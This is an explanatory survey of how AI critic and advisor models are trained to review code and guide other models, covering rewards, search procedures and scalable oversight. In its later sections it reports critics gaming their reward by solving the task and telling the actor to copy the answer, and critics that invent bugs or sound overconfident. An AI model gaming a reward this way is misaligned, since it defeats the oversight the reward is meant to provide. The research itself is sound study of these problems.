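Some of this trade-off is simple arithmetic. Suppose each claim in a critique has a 30% chance of identifying a particular bug and a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others. With $n$ claims, the chances of catching the bug and of making at least one false claim are

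$$P(\text{bug caught}) = 1 - 0.7^n, \qquad P(\text{false claim}) = 1 - 0.8^n$$

Going from two claims to five raises a critique's chance of catching the bug from 51% to 83%, and its chance of including a false claim from 36% to 67%. The individual claims are just as reliable, but on OpenAI's form, raters marked whether a critique contained *any* fake problem, so the longer critique would get a worse rating on that question.

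Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT's critiques more precise but also more cautious. On natural bugs, it could be less comprehensive than an ordinary ChatGPT model with a prompt. OpenAI therefore added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates longer critiques and uses the reward model to choose among them:

1. Add the marker that opens a quotation to the start of the critique. This forces the critic to quote a passage from the answer and comment on it. Generate four continuations.
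2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from both, along with any last paragraph that quotes nothing. Add another opening marker and generate four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques.
4. Keep the best two again and continue until there have been four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, for a total of 28.
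5. Choose the final critique from all 28, including the short ones from early rounds.

The last step picks the critique $c$ with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \lambda h(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $h(c)$ is the number of highlighted passages and $\lambda$ is the bonus for each one. Suppose a critique with two highlights scores 2.0 and one with four highlights scores 1.7. With a bonus of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 2.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one wins by 2.5 to 2.4.

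The developer can therefore change how aggressively the critic looks for problems without retraining it. OpenAI tried four bonuses, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the one that averaged four for its main results. The search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never as precise as CriticGPT's, so it can't replace training.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training ChatGPT, because collecting a set of ratings and training a model for each one was too expensive. They also say the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was still quite high in absolute terms. In the `/safedir` example, CriticGPT also warned that opening the file in read-only mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities", which the researchers list among its exaggerations.

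### What people add to a critic

When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often kept some comments unchanged and deleted others, but less often reworded comments or added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than the ones contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the ones contractors wrote alone.

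No setting of the search matched this combination. The search can only use the reward model's estimate of which critiques are good, while a contractor can check a comment by running the code and delete only that comment. Overall, though, raters did not clearly favor the teams over CriticGPT alone. They preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's 63% of the time.

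This advantage depends on people rejecting bad comments, which they don't always do. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs. Those who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They reported more minor issues than developers without help, but not a greater number of severe ones, and they saved no time. High-quality reviews didn't save time either, because developers still had to understand and check each comment. By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by trusting it when it was wrong.

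McAleese and colleagues warn that critics might remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce new, consistent ones. Consistent biases would be worse than random errors, which partly cancel out over many ratings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows a model's suggestions introducing a shared bias into subjective labels. In an experiment with 350 annotators, people who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. Language models appeared to perform better when the researchers evaluated them with the resulting labels.

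The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, so bad advice was common.

Raters who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI's verdict, which they couldn't see, was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%), and no less accurate when it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose further if the verdict was right (up to 86%) but fell significantly below that of unaided raters if it was wrong. In a later round with more practiced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate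 than working alone.

A critique normally states a conclusion, so it resembles the riskier kind of help. CriticGPT quotes the passage it objects to, which makes its comments easier to check, but a quotation from the answer under review isn't independent evidence.

If a critique becomes too difficult to check, a second critic could review it, an idea McAleese and colleagues left for future work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested it first with people in both roles. On high school mathematics questions, people answered 66.3% correctly alone, 82.5% after comparing two other people's answers, and 90.6% after also comparing two critiques of those answers. But the last group had much more material to work from. A majority vote over several ordinary critiques, which took about the same total effort, reached 86.6%. Across five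 subjects, critiquing critiques beat this kind of vote by zero to four points. Each subject had 64 questions, so the largest gain is fewer than three questions.

### How critics for people have changed

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code without access to the rest of the project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's later code reviewer, says CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had designed CriticGPT's search procedure. The newer reviewer can read a whole repository and run the code. When the team gave GPT-5 this access, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

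A better-informed critic can therefore improve both recall and precision, whereas a length bonus only trades one for the other. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) found something similar when agents looked for defects that researchers had inserted into apps. Claude Opus made fewer reports in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in a simple setup (237 versus 383), but those reports covered more of the defects and were more precise.

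OpenAI now gives precision priority, since developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves when correct, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the damage from a false alarm, the expected value is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

This is positive when

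$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing a further ten minutes. A bug that would waste an hour is then worth reporting if the critic assigns at least a 22% probability that it is real, while a flaw that would waste eight minutes needs 84%. A single confidence threshold for all comments would either hide serious bugs or let through too many trivial ones.

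The same team uses a more sensitive checker when training models to write code, because false alarms are acceptable there if the checker catches more errors. They warn against using one system for both purposes.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but an author can act on a wrong comment, and the figure doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

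Stronger models still make false criticisms. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct, and reviews by different AI systems overlapped much more than human reviews did.

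Researchers can estimate recall by inserting errors, and models can now insert them, as McAleese and colleagues suggested. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked a sample of model-inserted errors in research papers and found that 82.5% were valid. But models may insert the kinds of errors that other models easily notice. Researchers still struggle to measure precision, because when a reviewer criticizes a passage that nobody altered, only an expert can tell whether the problem is real.

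Comparing a critique with human comments does not settle this either. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human feedback into a checklist and matches the critique's claims to it. If a critique makes $a$ claims, the checklist has $h$ items and $M$ of them match, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

With a five-item checklist, a critique that makes four claims and matches three items scores 0.67. One that makes 12 claims and matches four items scores 0.47, even if its other eight claims are correct. A critic can easily make correct claims that aren't on the checklist. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of human reviewers' comments, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

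Critics that advise other models can also be trained on human feedback. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on AI answers from more than 7,000 people and had others use it to revise some of the answers. They then used this data to train one model to give feedback and another to apply it. With many drafts, critiques and revisions per question, the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, slightly ahead of the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 at the time.

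The feedback model learned to imitate people's written feedback on how helpful each answer was. Its training didn't measure whether a particular piece of feedback led to a better revision. The editing model learned from human revisions, but it often copied the original answer unchanged. People keep most of an answer when they edit it, so an unchanged copy already matches most of the words in the training examples. To discourage copying, the researchers had to add examples that paired good edits with unchanged copies.

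## Critics trained on what the advised model does with their advice

A critique can be accurate, specific and well written but still fail to improve the actor's answer. Human ratings can miss this because the rater usually judges a critique before anyone has acted on it. When the actor is a model, developers can measure the effect directly by giving it the critique and scoring its revised answer. They then use that score as the critic's reward. Developers don't need anyone to rate the critiques, but they do need a way to score the actor's answers.

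*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) introduced this approach, using PPO to train a small critic on the quality of GPT-3's revisions. GPT-3 was more than 200 times the critic's size and remained unchanged. For summaries and for plans for everyday tasks, the reward was the overlap in wording between the revision and a reference answer, so a good revision in different words received a low reward.

### Rewarding programs that pass their tests

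Xie and colleagues applied the idea to code, where unit tests give a more reliable reward. Their method, CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), trains Qwen2.5-Coder to criticize programs written by an unchanged copy of itself. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. Training tries to maximize the average reward of the revised program $y_1$,

$$J(\kappa) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y_1)\big]$$

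where $\kappa$ is the critic and the average runs over problems, first programs, critiques and revisions. The tests only supply the reward. In ordinary use, the critic sees the problem and the program but no test results.

An untrained critic's advice rarely leads to a working program, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to build on. Xie and colleagues therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning. They run each program on its tests and turn the result into a hint for the model that writes the critique. The hint is to praise the program briefly if it passes and to ask for a fresh start if it fails completely. If the program passes only some tests, the hint is a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The model must not mention the hint in its critique, and the researchers discard any critique that does. They then train the critic to write the same critiques without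 the hint.

This fine-tuning stage made the critic better at judging whether a program works, but no more useful as an advisor. After one round on CodeContests, the actor's accuracy was 8.36%, the same as with the untrained critic. The fine-tuned critic helped the actor fix more programs but also led it to break more. It may have learned to write as confidently as a reviewer who has seen the test results, even though it had not seen them.

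For the reinforcement learning stage, Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its value function gave unstable estimates of how good a critique was. They switched to GRPO, sampling eight critiques of each program and one revision per critique. As before, a critique's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

To see what this rewards, take the `/safedir` function again and suppose that one test requests a file in `/safedir-old` and another follows a symbolic link out of `/safedir`. A group of four critiques might turn out like this:

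| The critique asks the actor to | Tests passed after revision | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare whole directory names and resolve links | Both | 1 | +1.73 |
| Compare whole directory names | One | 0 | −0.58 |
| Open the file in read-only mode | None | 0 | −0.58 |
| Add comments | None | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful critique gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$ and each of the others gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The critique about directory names identified a real vulnerability, but training discourages it as much as the request for comments. This should even out over many programs, because the same advice would succeed on a function where directory names are the only problem.

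The critic learns nothing from a group in which every critique fails. On CodeContests, even the fully trained critic led the actor to fix only about one wrong program in twenty. If every wrong program had that chance of being fixed, a group of eight critiques would contain at least one success only about a third of the time.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless made a large difference. The table shows the results, in percent, for one round on CodeContests, where Qwen2.5-Coder alone solves 7.88% of problems. The rates are again shares of the initially wrong and initially right programs.

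| Critic | Accuracy after one round | Correction rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.5 | 23.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.8 | 38.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.67 | 5.3 | 26.1 |

The trained critic's advice fixed slightly fewer programs than GPT-4o's but broke fewer than half as many. After five rounds, accuracy reached 16.24%, about double the starting figure, and 0.85% of all problems had gone from right to wrong, the same share as after one round. The gains slowed, however, and accuracy would have reached 22% if the first round's rates had held for all five.

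The critic learned from revisions by Qwen2.5-Coder, but Xie and colleagues also tried it with GPT-4o, a stronger actor. The table gives the percentage of problems GPT-4o solved after one revision.

| Source of the critique | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
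| Trained Qwen2.5-Coder | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |

A weaker model can therefore help a stronger one, but most of the benefit was on CodeContests, where accuracy rose to 25.45% after five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, training made the critic's advice about two points less useful to GPT-4o, possibly because the trained critic recommends larger rewrites. When Qwen2.5-Coder followed its advice on LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

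Before training any critics, Xie and colleagues paired Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters as actors and critics, and gave the critics test results. They concluded that a critic weaker than its actor typically lowers accuracy, but their figures only partly support this. With a 7B critic, the 14B actor solved 9% fewer problems and the 32B actor solved the same number. With a 14B critic, the 32B actor solved 30% more. The 7B actor did worse even with the 32B critic. All the changes are multiples of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh, which suggests that each actor solved only about ten problems to begin with, so a 9% loss could be a single problem.

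### Rewarding the critic's verdict as well

If a critic's reward depends only on the actor's revised answer, a critic that flags a mistake the actor then fails to fix gets zero, the same as a critic that calls the wrong answer correct.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, investigated this problem by training a small critic, based on Qwen2.5-3B, on grade-school arithmetic. They tried three rewards, each calculated from whether the actor's two answers were right:

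| First answer → revision | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Extra weight on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Rewarding the critic for a correct revision, or for the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision, made it too conservative. It led the advised model to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it hardly improved at getting wrong answers fixed. Giving extra weight to corrections made the critic too aggressive. More wrong answers were corrected, but right answers were still at risk of being changed to wrong ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of first answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

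It makes sense that "revision is right" and "change in correctness" gave similar results, because for a given first answer they differ only by a constant, which disappears when training compares critiques of the same answer. With GRPO, the extra weight on corrections would disappear too. If the first answer is right, the reward with that weighting can only be 0.2 or 0, and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 or 0. A developer who uses GRPO therefore cannot make a critic bolder or more careful just by changing these reward values.

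Whether the first answer was already right matters more when training an actor, which may write a different first answer each time. *ReCrit* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer treats an actor that was right all along like one that used a critique to correct itself. It therefore scores separately each of the four transitions from a right or wrong first answer to a right or wrong final answer.

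Xi and colleagues' remedy is to reward the verdict directly, in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if it correctly judges whether the first answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The actor doesn't revise anything. In the second stage, the reward is

$$r = R(y_1) + 0.2\,r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is the reward from the first stage. A critic that flags a wrong answer now earns 0.2 even if the actor can't fix it, and 1.2 if the actor succeeds. A further penalty keeps the critic close to the version that came out of the first stage, so that it does not forget how to judge.

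With a 7-billion-parameter actor and critic, accuracy on the competition problems in MATH rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4% with the new one. The researchers' version of CTRL reached 53.9%. The new critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, and CTRL's 71.4%. On AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra questions, the advantage over CTRL was less than one point. None of these comparisons includes revision without a critique, so part of the gain over using no critic may come from the second attempt, but that would not explain the gap between the two critics.

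Rewarding verdicts at some point in training seems to matter more than having two separate stages. In tests of the 3B critic on MATH, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6%. Keeping it but removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy to 47.3%. Both versions still beat CTRL's 46.1%.

Xie and colleagues' results are similar. They measured how well their critic distinguished working programs from faulty ones with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score from 61.2 to 68.6, but reinforcement learning on revisions added only half a point. Critique-RL must have improved its critic's advice as well as its verdicts, because that critic still led to the most accurate revisions when Xi and colleagues told every critic which first answers were right.

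*ProCrit* (2026) uses a similar combination to train a critic that helps another model detect sarcasm in pictures with text. The critic earns one reward for accurately scoring the other model's first answer, and another if that model, which stays fixed, improves its answer after reading the feedback. Feedback that does not visibly improve the answer counts as neutral, so the critic gains nothing by adding generic advice.

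### Advising a model through its interface

None of these rewards requires access to the actor's weights, so Asawa and colleagues could train their advisors with cheap commercial actors and then use the advisors with more expensive ones.

On the tax test, the trained advisor raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 12 points, whereas an untrained advisor had lowered it. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had not been trained with that model. GPT-5.2 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini even though it is the stronger model. The test had 25 problems, all from the easiest level, so GPT-5.2's gain amounts to between four and five more right answers.

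For coding agents, Asawa and colleagues wanted an advisor that saves steps without lowering the number of bugs fixed. An attempt could take at most 40 steps, and the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{40 - \text{steps}}{40} & \text{if the agent fixes the bug} \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Fixing a bug in 20 steps earns a reward of 0.75, and fixing it in 14 earns 0.825. Saving six steps therefore adds 0.075, while failing to fix the bug earns nothing. The untrained advisor made the wrong trade under this reward, cutting Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7 while the share of bugs fixed fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, the agent averaged 14.4 steps and again fixed 61.2%.

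The same advisor reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3, or by 17%, without affecting the share of bugs fixed. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the bugs, including the 49 in the test set, came from one Python library, Tenacity. The advisor may therefore have learned more about that library than about how to advise coding agents in general, which would still be useful to a company that wants help with its own code.

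How much a new actor benefits depends on how well it already does the task. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor to help GPT-4o mini translate from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The advice raised GPT-4o mini's score for similarity to human translations from 33.1 to 45.8. GPT-5 started at 46.2 and rose only to 47.8. The advisor also helped a model from another company, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 40.2 to 45.1.

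If developers can train the actor, that still works better than training an advisor for it. On the translation task, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with a trained 3B advisor, and 42.4 after reinforcement learning of its own. The advisor thus achieved about 70% of the gain from training the actor for the same number of passes through the data. A critic can also improve an actor that has already been trained. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a small question-answering agent until its success rate stopped improving, at 49.7%, and then trained a critic for it, which raised the rate to 63.6%.

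### Advice on writing, where there is no test

Stories and research reports have no answer key, so the critic's reward has to come from a judge model. Kim and colleagues argue that having the judge rate the critique, or compare the revision with the first answer, doesn't show whether the critique helped. An actor may be unable to carry out a good critique, and a revision may improve for reasons unrelated to the advice.

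Their experiments with untrained models show that a better critique can be only slightly more useful. On 1,000 writing prompts, they replaced an 8B critic with a 32B or 70B one and kept the actor the same. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques higher with all five actors tested. But two of the actors followed the advice less closely, and the quality of the revisions improved by at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Giving the same critique to a larger actor instead raised the gain by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

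In one example, the actor, Qwen3-8B, had to revise a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters and themes. The 8B critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the actor did most of this. The 32B critic proposed coordinated changes to the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher, 9.00 compared with 8.33, but the actor carried out only isolated parts of it. The actor scored 3.50 for following the 32B critic's advice, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critic's.

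Kim and colleagues' reward, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), comes from a judge that reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge rates four things:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness
- whether the actor followed it
- whether the aspect it criticized improved
- whether the critique and revision still fit the original task

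The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the reward. The four ratings are there to make the judge address each question before it chooses this score, and no formula combines them.

The table compares critics by how much one revision raised Qwen3-8B's average WritingBench score, with two of the controls described earlier as baselines. The trained critics all have 8 billion parameters and differ only in their reward.

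| Critique given to the actor | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| From the TAIScore critic, but meant for another answer | +0.55 |
| From an untrained 120B critic | +1.49 |
| From a critic rewarded for highly rated critiques | +1.90 |
| From a critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| From the TAIScore critic | +2.78 |

Advice from the TAIScore critic improved the actor's score by 1.81 points more than revising without advice did, compared with 0.52 points for the untrained 120B critic, a model 15 times larger. Kim and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the actor for each critic, using revisions guided by that critic, and had three annotators compare the two copies' outputs on 50 prompts. Most annotators preferred the TAIScore version on 35 prompts and the other on seven, with seven ties and one split decision.

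TAIScore does better than a reward for better revisions, but it is less clear that more accurate credit assignment is the reason. In this experiment, the reward for better revisions had only three values, for better, equal or worse. If all four critiques in a group lead to a better revision, they get the same reward and the critic learns nothing from them, even if one revision is far better than the rest. TAIScore's ten-point scale can still give them different scores. A fair test would give both rewards an equally fine scale.

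The reward also depends on which model judges the revisions. To check this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions with the same instructions. When each judge had a preference between two revisions, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time. That is well above chance, but the other judge would have reversed the training signal in more than a fifth of these comparisons.

Kim and colleagues also tested how much a critic's training depends on the actor. They trained three copies of one critic, each with a different actor, and used all three to advise Qwen3-8B. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting revisions with DPO and measured how well it wrote without advice:

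| Actor used to train the critic | Qwen3-8B's gain |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.63 |

These gains can be compared with the result for the untrained 120B critic, whose critiques led to a gain of 3.08 after the same kind of training, but not with the earlier +2.78, which measures a single revision. The small critic therefore beat the large one only when it had trained with the right actor. Each figure comes from one training run, so it is unclear how much the gaps would vary if the experiment were repeated. The actor also changes as it learns, and retraining the critic along the way raised Qwen3-8B's gain to 4.39. ECHO, the method in *No More Stale Feedback*, does this kind of retraining for agents.

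Asawa and colleagues' advisors seem to transfer between actors more easily, probably because they supply facts, such as how to apply a tax rule or translate a phrase, that any capable actor can use. Advice on rewriting a story depends more on the actor's abilities.

### Giving credit to the right advice

Each reward treats some unhelpful critiques as if they had helped:

| Reward | What earns credit | What it can't distinguish |
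|---|---|---|
| Rating of the critique alone | Accurate, specific criticism | Advice the actor can carry out from advice it can't |
| Correct revision (CTRL) | A working final answer | A useful critique from a lucky revision |
| Correct revision and verdict (Critique-RL) | The same, plus a correct verdict | A correct explanation from a correct guess |
| Final result of the task (Asawa and colleagues) | Success after any amount of advice | The advice that mattered from the rest |
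| TAIScore | Valid advice, followed by the intended improvement | A real effect from one that looks plausible to the judge |

GRPO deals with part of the problem, since any improvement the actor would make anyway raises all the scores in a group by about the same amount and cancels out when the scores are compared. But a suggestion can still score well by luck. The request for comments in the `/safedir` example would have earned full credit if the actor had happened to fix both flaws while adding the comments.

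Averaging over several revisions per critique reduces the effect of luck, but Asawa and colleagues found this too expensive. Polezhaev and colleagues tried it with Caddie, their method for training critics that advise agents on searching for information and using tools. They stop the agent partway through a task, have the critic write 16 critiques of that situation, and let the agent finish the task with each one. Averaging over five continuations per critique made progress somewhat smoother but gave similar final results to using just one, apparently because luck cancels out over thousands of examples.

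Polezhaev and colleagues also tried comparing each critique with what the agent achieves without any advice. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time alone, and 30%, 50% and 70% of the time under three different critiques. All three beat no advice, so training encourages even the weakest, which would count as bad if the critiques were compared with their own average of 50%. As a critic improves, nearly everything it writes beats no advice, so the comparison becomes less useful for identifying the best critiques. In their trial, the critic trained this way improved quickly at first and later fell behind, though they tracked only one run on 20 tasks.

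The 4B critic trained with the simpler reward raised the success rate of an agent of the same size from 21.6% to 46.9% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several pieces of evidence. It also raised the success rate of the much larger Kimi K3 from 38.6% to 51.0%, whereas advice from an untrained copy of Kimi K3 lowered it to 30.2%. The agents could see only 8,192 tokens of text at a time, which probably explains why such a strong model did poorly alone. Gains were smaller when the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages.

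Credit is harder to assign when an agent receives many pieces of advice and the reward comes only at the end. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds suitable flights without help but guesses the passenger's identification number, so the booking fails. A review of the failure might reasonably suggest better advice about looking up the passenger and more detailed advice about searching for flights, but only the advice about the passenger would change the result.

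AdviSD tries to learn mainly from advice that had an effect. After an unsuccessful task, another model proposes corrections to as many as five of the advisor's decisions. The advisor then estimates how probable the actor's recorded response was, once with the advice in view and once without it. For a response of $T$ tokens, the average difference is

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p(y_t \mid \text{with advice}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{without advice})\big]$$

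where each probability also takes the earlier tokens of the response into account. If $d$ is close to zero, the advice apparently made no difference, and training ignores the correction. To set the threshold, Agrawal and colleagues measure how much $d$ changes when they insert advice from unrelated tasks. They also keep proposed corrections for moments when the advisor gave no advice, since the formula cannot detect missing advice.

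On BFCL-v3, which measures how well models use software tools over several turns, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 57.8% alone, 56.1% with an untrained 8B advisor, 61.4% with one trained only on final results, and 67.8% with AdviSD. Choosing the same number of corrections at random gave 62.9%, so most of the improvement over training only on final results depended on which corrections the advisor learned from. However, the formula uses the advisor's probabilities because the actor's are not available through its interface. It therefore measures how much the advisor predicted its words would matter, which is only a rough guide to whether they did.

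A critic can also earn its reward by doing the actor's job. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on a task the actor can finish in one step, the critic's best strategy may be to solve it and tell the actor to copy the answer. Something close to this happened in one of Asawa and colleagues' experiments. An advisor had to learn how long different people like their reviews to be, using only their names and a score for each finished review. Before training, it recommended 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein* for someone who wanted ten. After training, it recommended eight to ten words and included a finished review of about that length as an example.

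Xie and colleagues' prompt forbids the critic to give direct solutions, but their reward does not penalize the critic for giving them. A critic that solves the task itself can help only while it is better at the task than the actor, so its high score in training may not carry over to a stronger actor. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend their method for tasks where the actor still has to search, use tools or talk to someone after reading the advice.

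## Asking for advice during a long task

An agent that searches, uses tools or talks to customers may take dozens of steps, so a critic has no single finished answer to read. Someone has to decide when the actor gets advice, how much of its work the critic sees and what the critic may send back. Timing also matters more than it does for a draft, because an agent that misreads a bug report at step 3 may spend the next 30 steps fixing the wrong function, and a booking agent may be unable to restore a flight it has canceled.

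Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, write the decision to consult a critic as a switch, $\delta_t$. At step $t$, the actor reads the history $h_t$ (the task and everything that has happened so far) and proposes an action $\hat a_t$. If the switch is off, the agent carries out the proposal. If it is on, the critic writes a comment $c_t$ and the actor chooses again:

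$$a_t \begin{cases} = \hat a_t & \text{if } \delta_t = 0 \\ \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, \hat a_t, c_t) & \text{if } \delta_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

Systems differ mainly in what determines when the actor gets advice. A developer can set the schedule in advance, as Asawa and colleagues did by having their advisor comment after every five actions. This is simple, but the advice may come when nothing is wrong. The actor can also ask for advice, which takes no extra compute on steps where it doesn't ask, but an actor that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. A critic that reads every step can catch such an actor, but this takes more compute.

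Asking for advice often can require the critic to read many tokens because the history keeps growing. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the critic rereads the whole history each time, a critic that comments after every step reads 820,000 tokens over 40 steps. Commenting after every fifth step reduces the total to 180,000, and a single consultation after step 5 takes 5,000.

### Advice at every step

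Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, tested the most thorough schedule with a method called Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI). At each step, the actor proposes five possible actions. The critic considers whether each one contributes to the task, whether the environment allows it and whether it wastes effort. It grades each action from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggests a revision. The actor reads all five critiques and writes its final action, which need not be one of the five. Each step therefore requires 11 generated texts instead of one.

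The actor and the critic both started as Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 wrote the critic's training examples while looking at an expert's solution, and the researchers kept only the critiques from runs where the actor went on to succeed. In the tests, the trained critic did not see the expert's solution. The table shows the untrained actor's scores, out of 100, on online shopping (WebShop), school science experiments in a text world (ScienceWorld) and crafting items from Minecraft (TextCraft).

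| Help at each step | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| The actor's own critiques | 1.5 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 10.2 |
| A trained model's scores, without text | 30.4 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Critiques from GPT-4o | 17.8 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| Critiques from the trained 8B critic | 56.8 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 61.4 |

The small critic beat GPT-4o by 29 points, probably because it had learned how these three environments work. An actor can learn that too. After Yang and colleagues trained the actor on expert solutions, it averaged 51.7 without any critic. It scored 76.1 on WebShop, well above the untrained actor's score with the critic, but only 32.9 on ScienceWorld, where the critic was much more useful. However, the paper says that the ScienceWorld training tasks came from that benchmark's test set, which may have inflated the scores.

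### How Anthropic's advisor tool works

Most steps in a long task are routine, and having an expensive model comment on all of them could cost as much as having it do the work. Anthropic's advisor tool, which came out in April 2026 and was still in beta in December, lets a cheaper Claude model do the task and consult a stronger one when it chooses. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the technical documentation, describes what happens in a consultation:

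1. The actor calls the advisor as it would any other tool, but the call is empty. The actor decides only when to ask.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the full transcript. This includes the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the actor has written so far in the current turn.
3. The advisor follows separate instructions from Anthropic and writes its advice. It cannot use tools.
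4. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and returns only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, which developers can cap. With some advisor models, the developer's own program receives the advice only in encrypted form.
5. The actor continues the task. If the consultation fails, for instance because the transcript is too long for the advisor, the actor gets an error message and carries on without advice.

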